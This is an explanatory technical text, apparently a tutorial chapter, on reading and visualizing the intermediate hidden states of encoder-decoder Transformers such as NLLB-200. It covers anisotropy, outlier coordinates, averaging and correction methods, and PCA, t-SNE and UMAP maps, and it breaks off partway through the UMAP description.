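# Interpreting the intermediate layers of encoder-decoder Transformers through visualization

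## Encoders, decoders and their hidden states

An encoder-decoder Transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into its French translation or a recording of speech into a transcript. The encoder reads the input, and the decoder writes the output one small piece at a time. Both are stacks of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for each piece of text or sound. To learn what happens between input and output, researchers study the lists from the layers in between. People can't read these lists directly, so researchers turn them into maps, scores or text.

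Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their translation model had six layers in both the encoder and the decoder, and 512 numbers in each list. Later models are mostly larger, but the order of the steps has changed little. This section uses NLLB-200 as its example, a model Meta trained to translate among 200 languages. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, studied its 600-million-parameter version, which has 12 encoder layers, 1,024 numbers per list (the model's width) and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

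### From words to vectors

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and each token has a number. Hugging Face's *NLLB* page, the manual for a software library that runs the model, lists seven tokens for "How was your day?": 256047, 13374, 1398, 4260, 4039, 248130 and 2. The first is a tag for English, the last marks the end of the sentence, and the five between them represent the four words and the question mark. Until April 2023 the library put the language tag last instead of first, so anyone comparing hidden states position by position with an older study has to allow for a shift of one.

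The model then looks up each number in an embedding table, which has one row of 1,024 numbers per token. The table has 256,000 rows, so it holds about 262 million numbers, more than two fifths of the model's parameters. The token "day" gets the same row in every sentence and at every position. Attention, the next step, does not account for word order by itself, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each row a second vector built from sines and cosines of the token's position. The first layer receives a table of 7 rows and 1,024 columns.

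### Inside an encoder layer

Each encoder layer does two things to the table. The first is self-attention, in which the tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies every row by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token. To update "day", it takes the dot product of that token's query with all seven keys, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies the softmax function, which turns the seven results into positive weights that add up to 1. The update for "day" is the sum of the seven values under those weights. For all tokens at once:

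$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $QK^{T}$ is a 7-by-7 table with one score for each pair of tokens. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of width 64, joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by one more matrix.

The second step is a small feed-forward network, which handles each row separately:

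$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

In the 2017 Transformer, the feed-forward layer expands each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and reduces the vector to 512 numbers again. No information passes between tokens in this layer.

Neither step replaces the row it works on. The layer adds the result of each step to what was there before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total its current name, the residual stream. If $a^{(k)}$ and $f^{(k)}$ are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward step in layer $k$, then, leaving normalization aside, the hidden state of a token after layer $l$ is

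$$h^{(l)}=h^{(0)}+\sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)}+f^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the row that entered the first layer. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. That makes it reasonable to follow a token upward and compare layer 5 with layer 6, since layer 6 holds everything in layer 5 plus two further terms. Elhage and colleagues wrote about decoder-only models, and tiny ones at that, with no more than two layers and no feed-forward steps. The additions are the same in an encoder, though, and the term carries over.

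Layer normalization complicates the sum. It takes the 1,024 numbers of one row, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each number:

$$\text{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a range in which training is stable. Vaswani and colleagues computed LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where "sublayer" means either of the two steps, so their model rescales the running total twice in every layer. Many later models normalize only the copy that goes into each step and leave the total unchanged. The plain sum above therefore describes hidden states exactly in those later models but only approximately in the original. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their equations because it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices up to a variable scale.

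After 12 layers, "How was your day?" has produced 12 tables, each with 7 rows of 1,024 numbers, one row per token. Each row is a hidden state, and each table is the representation of the sentence at that layer. The 12 tables hold 86,016 numbers in total, and a 30-token sentence would produce 368,640.

Software usually also returns the embedding output, as a thirteenth table before the others, so authors number the layers differently. Mathewson drops the embedding output and calls the first layer's output Layer 0, while Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, use layer 0 for the embeddings. Mathewson's "Layer 6" is therefore the encoder's seventh layer, while "layer 6" in *DecoderLens* is the sixth.

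Each hidden state starts as the embedding of one token, but attention mixes in information from the others. To estimate how much of the original token remains in the final layer, *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) splits the output of every attention block into one vector per input token, measures how close each vector is to the output, and multiplies the resulting shares through the layers. In a 6-layer German-English model, the token at the same position accounted for 41% of the final hidden state. In M2M, a 12-layer model for 100 languages, it accounted for more than 47%. Earlier work by Brunner and colleagues on an encoder-only model put the share at only about 10%, yet they could recover the token's identity from its final hidden state 93% of the time. The share evidently depends a good deal on the method of measurement.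 By either method, a top-layer hidden state labelled "day" contains much information from the rest of the sentence.

### The decoder

The encoder runs once per sentence. The decoder runs once for every token it writes, and each time it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the source sentence $x$ and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole translation $y$ is the product of these steps:

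$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

To translate into French with NLLB-200, the user forces the first output token to be the French language tag. The decoder turns the tokens so far into embeddings and passes them through its own stack of layers. Self-attention works as in the encoder, except that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of zero.

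The next step is cross-attention, which the encoder lacks. The query comes from the decoder's token, and the keys and values come from the encoder's last table. For each French token, each head computes seven weights, one for every token of "How was your day?", and takes the weighted sum of the seven values. A feed-forward step completes the layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the newest hidden state by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest procedure, the model appends the most likely token to the output and repeats the process until it produces the end marker. If the French output has nine tokens, each decoder layer has produced a 9-by-1,024 table.

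The decoder has a residual stream of its own, and the encoder's does not flow into it. Ferrando and colleagues write the cross-attention block as

$$\tilde{y}_t=\text{LN}\!\left(\text{MHA}(e)+\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t\right)$$

where $e$ is the encoder's output, MHA is attention with several heads, and $\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t$ is the result of the decoder's self-attention. The term that the layer carries over unchanged is the second one, from the decoder's side. Everything from the source sentence arrives through the first, after a set of learned matrices and a weighted average have transformed it.

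Langedijk and colleagues point out that a decoder's intermediate hidden state lies on the same running sum as its final one, so one can apply the output matrix to it early and see which words come out, but that there is no such shortcut for encoder states. In the standard design, the decoder receives only the hidden states from the encoder's last layer, often after one more normalization. In a 12-layer encoder, layers 1 to 11 therefore affect the translation only through layer 12. Some researchers have built models whose decoders attend to all encoder layers, but NLLB-200, Flan-T5 and Whisper use the standard design.

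### One point per token or one per sentence

The token view treats seven rows of 1,024 numbers as seven points in a 1,024-dimensional space. Each token has its own point, so a researcher can check whether "day" moves closer to its French counterpart from one layer to the next. A hundred sentences of seven tokens each give 700 points per layer.

The sentence view replaces the seven rows with their average:

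$$s^{(l)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging the token vectors in each layer gives one sentence vector per layer and reduces the 86,016 numbers to 12,288. A 7-token English sentence and its 9-token translation give tables of different shapes, with no obvious way to pair their rows, but their sentence vectors have the same length. However, the average no longer shows what each token contributed, and it can give weight to tokens that carry no words. In "How was your day?" the language tag and the end marker are two of the seven rows and make up 29% of the average, compared with 7% in a 30-token sentence. Leaving them out can therefore affect results for short inputs, especially in a study of how strongly a model marks the language of a sentence.

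Hidden states can also be averaged over part of a sentence. To compare 101 basic concepts across 135 languages, Mathewson put each foreign word into a fixed English sentence ("I saw a {word} near the river.") and averaged the hidden states of only that word's tokens. Self-attention had already carried some content from the English tokens into those states, so he also ran each word by itself.

To compare two such vectors, most studies use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

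$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is exactly 1 even though the second vector is twice as long, because the measure ignores length. The arithmetic is the same for vectors of 1,024 numbers. A high value is harder to interpret than it looks, because the hidden states of a trained model tend to point in similar directions whatever the input.

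### Related designs and the models in use

Other Transformers keep only the encoder or only the decoder. Encoder-only models such as BERT learn to fill in masked words from the context on both sides, and people use them to classify or compare texts. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that users get a sentence vector from these models either by averaging the token vectors or by taking the vector of a special token at the start of the input. Decoder-only models such as GPT drop cross-attention and treat the input as the beginning of the text to continue, so a single residual stream runs from the first embedding to the predicted word. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because some systems that serve decoder-only models process the prompt and generate the answer on separate hardware, a split that *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) points out is similar to having an encoder and a decoder.

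Most general-purpose language models are decoder-only. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this much more to the success of the GPT series than to any failure of the older encoder-decoder design. They trained both kinds from scratch at Google DeepMind, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining and did far better on tasks they had not yet seen instructions for. The encoder-decoder models caught up after instruction tuning, and they ran considerably faster.

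For text, the most recent open family among the encoder-decoders considered here is Google's T5Gemma line. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) initialized both the encoder and decoder with the weights of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, and trained them further on about 2 trillion tokens. The models accept images as well as text and come in three sizes, the largest with a 4-billion-parameter encoder and a decoder of the same size. Their decoder differs from the 2017 design in a way that matters for interpretation, because it merges self-attention and cross-attention into one step. In the earlier example, the English input and the French output so far would share a total attention weight of 1. In a test model, this change reduced the number of parameters by 6.5% and lowered average performance by about 0.3 points. The encoder's output still enters the decoder only through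 attention, so the two residual streams remain separate. Interpretability studies more often examine the older Flan-T5, whose "large" version has 24 encoder layers of width 1,024.

Meta has followed NLLB-200 with a translation system for more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà, 2026) presents it in two forms, a decoder-only model and an encoder-decoder called OMT-NLLB. OMT-NLLB also derives from a decoder-only model, since it builds on a multilingual space derived from Llama 3.

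The encoder-decoder has remained most competitive in speech recognition. In the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of speech recognizers, the systems with the lowest average error rates in English combined a Conformer encoder, which adds convolution to the Transformer layer, with a Transformer or language-model decoder. Encoders from OpenAI's Whisper remain popular because they cover up to 99 languages. Among the ranked systems with these two types of decoder, 22 used a Whisper encoder and 10 used a Conformer.

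Each row in a speech encoder's tables represents a slice of audio, and the number of rows depends on how the model shortens the recording first. The models in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) reduce the number of slices by a factor of four before the first encoder layer. At a typical 100 input slices per second, one second of speech becomes 25 hidden states per layer, several times the number of words a person can say in that time.

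## Why the hidden states are hard to read

The 1,024 numbers in an NLLB-200 hidden state are hard to read for several reasons, and correcting for one often leaves the others in place.

### A single number need not mean anything

The numbers in a hidden state are coordinates along 1,024 axes. Nothing in the arithmetic requires an axis to correspond to a property such as tense or topic. Take the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.96. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (−0.71, 4.95) and (0.71, 4.95). Every number is different, but both vectors still have length 5, their dot product is still 24 and their cosine similarity is still 0.96. The same holds in 1,024 dimensions for any rotation matrix $R$, because $R^{T}R$ is the identity matrix:

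$$(Ru)\cdot(Rv)=u^{T}R^{T}R\,v=u\cdot v$$

Rotating every vector in the residual stream need not change the translation. If someone also adjusted each layer's matrices to match, the queries, keys and values would stay the same. This works exactly only in models that normalize the copy of the stream going into each step. In the 2017 design, layer normalization rescales each coordinate of the stream itself by its own learned factor, so the model depends more on the particular axes.

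Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, and one direction can involve all 1,024 coordinates. But the argument shows only that a model can work without meaningful axes. Trained models do treat some axes differently from others, and a few coordinates with very large values cause much of the difficulty described below.

### A token's hidden state contains other tokens

Attention mixes information across token positions in every layer, so a token's final hidden state represents more than its own word. If every layer mixed in the same share and no information returned to the token it came from, Ferrando and colleagues' estimates would mean that each layer takes about 14% of a token's state from other positions in the 6-layer German-English model and about 6% in the 12-layer M2M.

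Some positions also have uses unrelated to their token. In the German-English model, the decoder's cross-attention often puts large weights on the end marker of the source sentence, although that position contributes almost nothing to the result. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more weight the end marker received, the more of the decoder's state came from the words already generated. They concluded that the model attends to the end marker when it does not need the source.

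Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the effect of context by comparing the hidden states of the same word in different sentences. He ran sentences from a series of public sentence-similarity tests through BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network, and analyzed the words that occurred in at least five contexts. In all three models, a word's vectors became less alike in higher layers. On average, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance in its hidden states. Words like "the" and "of" varied more than most, although they are hardly ambiguous. The variety of contexts a word appears in seems to spread its vectors out more than its variety of meanings does, so nobody can compile a dictionary with one vector for each sense of a word.

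### Most hidden states point in similar directions

If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, two randomly chosen words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. Ethayarajh found an average of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in its last layer. Because of this unevenness, called anisotropy, even vectors with a high similarity score can be less alike than average. For example, if one word's vectors in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95 and random words in the same layer average 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to each other than those of random words, although 0.95 alone would suggest that context barely affects the word.

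A single coordinate can produce such high cosine similarities. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and a length of $\sqrt{101}$ each, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular and have a similarity of 0. The high similarity comes entirely from the first coordinate, which is the same in both vectors and so doesn't distinguish them.

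Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, checked whether trained models behave this way. Cosine similarity is a sum of terms $u_i v_i/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, each of which is one coordinate's contribution. They ran 85,000 Wikipedia tokens through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all of width 768, and averaged the terms over 500,000 random token pairs. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied about 99% of the average similarity. In the last layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

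A large but constant coordinate would do limited harm, since it would raise all similarity scores by a similar amount. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore deleted the top coordinate and recomputed the similarities. In layer 11 of BERT, the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so largely different pairs now counted as similar. The dominant coordinates responded mostly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Yet setting the dominant coordinates of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero in the final layer barely changed the predictions, so cosine similarity in those two models depended mainly on coordinates with little influence on the output.

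Newer models have the same problem. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 decoder-only models of up to 14 billion parameters and found similarities between 0.86 and 0.99 for random pairs in the layers they compared. Similarities are also high in encoders. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports averages from 0.78 to 0.98 for random pairs of sentences in four Turkish encoders, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports 0.94 in even the least affected layer of StarEncoder, an encoder for program code.

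*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) provides the broadest measurements for encoder-decoders. Average similarity was extremely high in the decoders of T5 and its byte-level version, ByT5. In Whisper and two other speech models, it was at least 0.2 in every layer. This chance level differs so much between models and layers that a raw similarity of 0.9 can't be interpreted without it.

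The size of the largest coordinates varies just as widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. Where such values occur, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90% of a layer's variance. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes coordinates that are large for most tokens from those that take a huge value at only a few positions. The two LLaMA2 models tested had 10 and 25 coordinates of the first kind, none of which was also of the second kind.

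The isolated values have fairly predictable locations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them in fixed coordinates, at the start of the input and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in the early layers, persist through the middle and shrink towards the end. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found very long vectors at the first position in GPT-2 and LLaMA, and they warn that a few such vectors can hide the structure of all the others in a plot. Leaving out the first token is an obvious remedy, but in NLLB-200 that token is the language tag, so its removal also changes how much language information remains in the data.

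### Is anisotropy built into Transformers?

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation involves rare words. Training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all others. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so training keeps pushing its embedding in the same way, and according to this account the whole set of vectors ends up shifted in a common direction. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) similarly attributes the large coordinates of BERT and RoBERTa to the uneven frequency of words rather than to the architecture.

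Godey and colleagues tested this explanation on models for which rare words should not matter. Models that work on characters or on bytes, as ByT5 does, seemed even more anisotropic than those that use word fragments. Most of the speech and image Transformers they tested were anisotropic too. When they fed artificial inputs into a Transformer layer with random, untrained weights, the outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were. Across saved checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and the average key moved along a common line, in the same or opposite directions. That produces larger scores, which let attention concentrate on a few tokens. On this view, anisotropy is a side effect of learning to concentrate attention.

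The results make it unlikely that rare words are the only cause of anisotropy. They don't fully support the word "inherent" in the title, though, because the image Transformer MiT had almost no anisotropy and ViT, another image Transformer, had little. Self-attention probably makes anisotropy more likely but not inevitable.

Word frequency may still play a part. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked token embeddings during training. In two families of decoder-only models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlation was −0.2 in one size and 0.1 in another. The paper suggests that EuroBERT's different training task and more balanced mix of languages weaken the effect, which would also be relevant to multilingual translation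 models.

Bernas and colleagues also argue that anisotropy may help a model concentrate on fewer dimensions. This fits the results of Holmström and colleagues, in which the two model families that best transferred skills from English to other languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic. Anisotropy makes similarity harder to measure, but it doesn't necessarily harm the model.

### The same information can move between layers

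Comparing layers adds a further difficulty, because a model can keep a piece of information and change the direction that represents it. Suppose a two-number hidden state marks the past tense as (1, 0). The next layer adds (−1, 1), and the running total becomes (0, 1). The mark is still there, but the cosine similarity between the old state and the new one is 0, and a test that reads only the first coordinate no longer finds it. This is representational drift. (Some authors, including Godey and colleagues, use "drift" for the common shift of all vectors in one layer, which is a different matter.)

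Holmström and colleagues found a possible case when they used probes to look for language identity. A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, while the model itself stays fixed, to test whether a property can be predicted from them. In each layer, they trained one probe on the leading principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, using enough to cover 98% of the variance. They trained another on the remainder. The probes had to distinguish ten languages, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. In layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B and layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3, the probes trained on the leading components did no better than chance, while those trained on the remainder were 96 to 99% accurate.

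Holmström and colleagues say that the language information moved in those layers, although the leading components alone would suggest that the models had discarded it. Part of the change may be in how the components rank. In the most affected layers, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance, so they could have taken the top ranks while the language information stayed where it was. Either way, a method that keeps only the leading components would miss that information. Holmström and colleagues did not test encoders and make no claim about them.

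Drift probably varies across layers. Ning and colleagues cite experiments in which language models kept working fairly well after researchers swapped or deleted middle layers, which suggests that those layers share a format. The earliest and latest layers do different work from the middle ones. In an encoder-decoder, the two halves also have separate residual streams, so there is no reason to expect a direction that marks the past tense in one to do so in the other. Drift is also one reason why text read out from an early layer can be nonsense even when the layer contains the relevant information.

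### What averaging loses

Averaging the token vectors into one sentence vector loses much of the information in the hidden states, because many different tables of hidden states have the same average. For example, the token vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), and so do two token vectors that are both (1, 1). The average may still capture the overall meaning. *LinguaMap* (2026), which compares prompts in different languages layer by layer, states that it does so robustly even when the languages split into tokens very differently.

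Averaging especially obscures word order. The average of the plain token embeddings is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Position and attention make the averages of the hidden states differ, but these averages do not show which token was responsible. The loss is greater for speech. *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (2026) averages Whisper-small's hidden states over all the time steps of an utterance, producing one vector of 768 numbers per layer. Such a vector can help show whether a recording contains impaired speech, but not when the impairment occurs.

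How well an average represents its tokens also depends on the model and the layer. Ethayarajh measured the similarity between each word's vector and the average of its sentence, then subtracted the similarity between random words. In ELMo, the words of a sentence grew closer together in higher layers. In BERT they mostly moved apart, and in GPT-2 they were no more alike than words from different sentences. A sentence vector can therefore change between layers because its tokens spread out or draw together.

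Averaging can also increase anisotropy. Suppose each token vector consists of a shared vector $m$ and an individual part with average squared length $s^2$, and the individual parts are unrelated. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves $m$ as it was, but the individual parts partly cancel and their squared length falls to $s^2/n$. The similarity of two random averages is then roughly

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+s^2/n}$$

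If $\lVert m\rVert^2$ and $s^2$ are equal, the similarity is 0.5 between two random tokens, 0.88 between two random 7-token sentences, and 0.97 between two random 30-token sentences. The tokens of a real sentence are related, so the actual effect should be smaller, but longer texts can still look more alike simply because they are longer.

Sample length distorts similarity measurements in practice. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, the similarity between each programming language and English correlated strongly with the average length of the code samples, by up to 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Comparisons between programming languages were less affected, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.49.

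### Corrections and what they remove

The simplest correction leaves the vectors alone and adjusts the score. Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of random pairs in the same layer. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also uses a random-pair average $\mu$ to rescale the result, since in several Qwen models $\mu$ was above 0.90:

$$\frac{\cos(u,v)-\mu}{1-\mu}$$

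With $\mu=0.90$, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.5. This rescaling makes layers and models easier to compare, but it can't change which pairs in a layer are most similar, so if one coordinate determined the ranking before, it still does.

Centering subtracts the sample mean from each vector. This removes a shift common to all the vectors, but it also makes every similarity score depend on the sample. In the earlier example, the mean of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is (10, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), and the similarity goes from 0.99 to −1. Any two different vectors centered on their own mean give −1, so the mean has to come from a large and varied sample.

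The choice of mean also matters. Mathewson subtracted a separate mean for each language in NLLB-200, which raised the ratio of distances between concepts to distances within them from 1.15 to 2.46 for words without context. This is useful for studying meaning, but it would remove the average differences between languages that a study of language identity needs. In other models, the common shift may not be the main problem. Godey and colleagues found that layers with a longer mean vector were also more anisotropic in most of the word-fragment models they tested, but they found no significant link in Whisper-base. The test could easily miss a real link because a model has few layers. Still, centering may help less with Whisper than with T5.

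Two stronger corrections also deal with coordinates that vary a great deal. Standardization subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have the same spread. All-but-the-top subtracts the mean and then removes the $k$ leading principal components $u_1,\dots,u_k$:

$$\tilde h=(h-\bar h)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((h-\bar h)\cdot u_j\big)\,u_j$$

Timkey and van Schijndel compared these methods on four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardization brought the models closest to the human ratings overall. Centering alone helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates still varied far more than the rest. All-but-the-top, with seven components removed, did poorly in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The late layers seemed to represent word meaning badly before correction,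 but after standardization they did about as well as the middle layers or better, so the apparent decline came from the measurement.

However, large coordinates and leading components can contain real information. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) raised the number of outlier coordinates from 2 to 62 in BERT and from 4 to 64 in RoBERTa, but lowered it in one other model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that such coordinates help language models favor frequent words. Removing these coordinates could delete part of what the model has learned. There is also little evidence that the corrections improve models in use. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites an extensive comparison by Ding and colleagues that found no statistically significant gain on practical tasks.

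The result of Holmström and colleagues points to a risk for layer-by-layer studies. If the leading components contain language identity in only some layers, removing the same number from every layer takes out different information in different layers, and the correction itself may then cause a difference between layers. A researcher can check for this by varying the number of components removed. Mathewson, who removed three from NLLB-200's final layer, repeated the analysis with none, one, five and ten removed. The ranking of concepts by similarity across languages hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98.

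## What a two-dimensional map keeps and what it distorts

A two-dimensional map, or projection, turns each hidden state or sentence vector into a point on a page. Researchers drew well-known maps of this kind for a translation model in 2019. The drawing method produces some of the clusters and gaps on such a map, though readers tend to take them all for properties of the model. The three most common methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, keep different information. Much of the evidence on their reliability comes from biology, where researchers use them to sort cells by gene activity.

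### Why no map can keep everything

Four sentence vectors can all lie at distance 1 from one another in three dimensions, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but not in a plane. Three of them can form an equilateral triangle with sides of 1, but the only point in the plane equally far from its corners is the centre, which is 0.58 from each. If the four points form a square with sides of 1, the two diagonals are 1.41, and a reader would conclude that two of the six pairs of sentences differ more than the rest, although all six differ equally.

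The problem grows with the number of points. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, while 1,024 dimensions allow 1,025. Hidden states are not exactly equidistant, but high-dimensional vectors often come close. If each point consists of 100 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, two points are typically about 14.1 apart, and the standard deviation of that distance is only about 1. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) cite their own proof that any method restricted to a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents the neighborhoods in almost all datasets.

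Multidimensional scaling (MDS) tries to reproduce all the distances as well as possible. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, tried it on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The distances between the vectors were nearly all alike, and the map showed no useful structure. The other methods give up on preserving most of the distances to show something else.

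### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows the directions in which the vectors vary most. It subtracts the mean $\bar h$ from every vector $h_i$ and finds the direction $u_1$ along which the results have the greatest variance:

$$u_1=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

The second direction, $u_2$, has the greatest variance among those perpendicular to $u_1$. The position of a vector on the map is then

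$$z_i=\big(u_1\cdot(h_i-\bar h),\ u_2\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)$$

PCA picks the two directions that allow the best reconstruction of the original vectors from two numbers each. The solution is exact and uses no random start, so running PCA again gives the same map, except that an axis may point the other way.

PCA rotates the data and keeps only two coordinates, so two points can never be farther apart on the map than the original vectors are. A wide gap on a PCA map therefore also exists in the hidden states, but two overlapping points may be far apart in one of the missing directions. In a PCA map of human genotypes by de Bodt and colleagues, one group overlapped with others in the first two components but separated from them in the third.

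The share of the total variance that the two directions cover indicates how much the map leaves out. De Bodt and colleagues report a share of 49% for one set of mouse brain cells but only 6.6% for the Wikipedia paragraphs. A map with a high share can still be uninformative, because when a few coordinates have very large values, as in some of the language models described above, the first component may show little else.

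PCA has few settings, but its result depends on how the data are prepared. Standardizing the coordinates prevents those with large values from dominating the map. Ning and colleagues do not subtract the mean, so that the origin stays in place on the map. Without this subtraction, the first axis in a strongly anisotropic layer mainly follows the direction that all the hidden states share.

### t-SNE

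Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, in 2008. It arranges points so that neighbors among the original vectors are also neighbors on the map. For each point $i$, it converts the distances to all other points into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert h_j-h_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert h_k-h_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

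Nearby points receive large shares and distant points almost none. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point and depends on the main setting, the perplexity. The software adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of the shares equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. If 30 neighbors had equal shares and all other points had none, the perplexity would be 30, so the setting is roughly the effective number of neighbors. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended values between 5 and 50. A point in a sparse region gets a larger $\sigma_i$, so it has as many effective neighbors as a point in a dense region.

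The method then averages the shares in both directions, $P_{ij}=(P_{i|j}+P_{j|i})/2n$, and computes a similar quantity for the positions $y_i$ on the map:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The map's similarity formula, $1/(1+d^2)$, declines more slowly with distance $d$ than a bell curve such as $\exp(-d^2)$, which gives moderately similar points more room. Two points whose similarity is a tenth of the maximum are 3 apart on the map, but would be about 1.5 apart with the bell curve.

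Finally, t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Separating neighbors raises the mismatch much more than drawing distant points close together. If a pair has $P=0.1$ but the map gives it $Q=0.01$, its term is $0.1\times\ln 10$, or 0.23. In the opposite case, with $P=0.01$ and $Q=0.1$, the term is −0.023. Drawing distant points close together raises the total only indirectly, because the $Q$ values must add up to 1 and other pairs receive less. The exact distance between two far-apart groups has almost no effect on the total. The mismatch also has many local minima, so the starting layout can affect the result.

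### UMAP

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018, also works with neighbors. It connects each point to its $k$ nearest neighbors and gives each connection a weight $v_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which declines with distance. The decline is slower where points are sparse. Points that are not among each other's nearest neighbors have a weight of 0. The map has its own weights, $w_{ij}=1/(1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b})$, and UMAP moves the points to reduce

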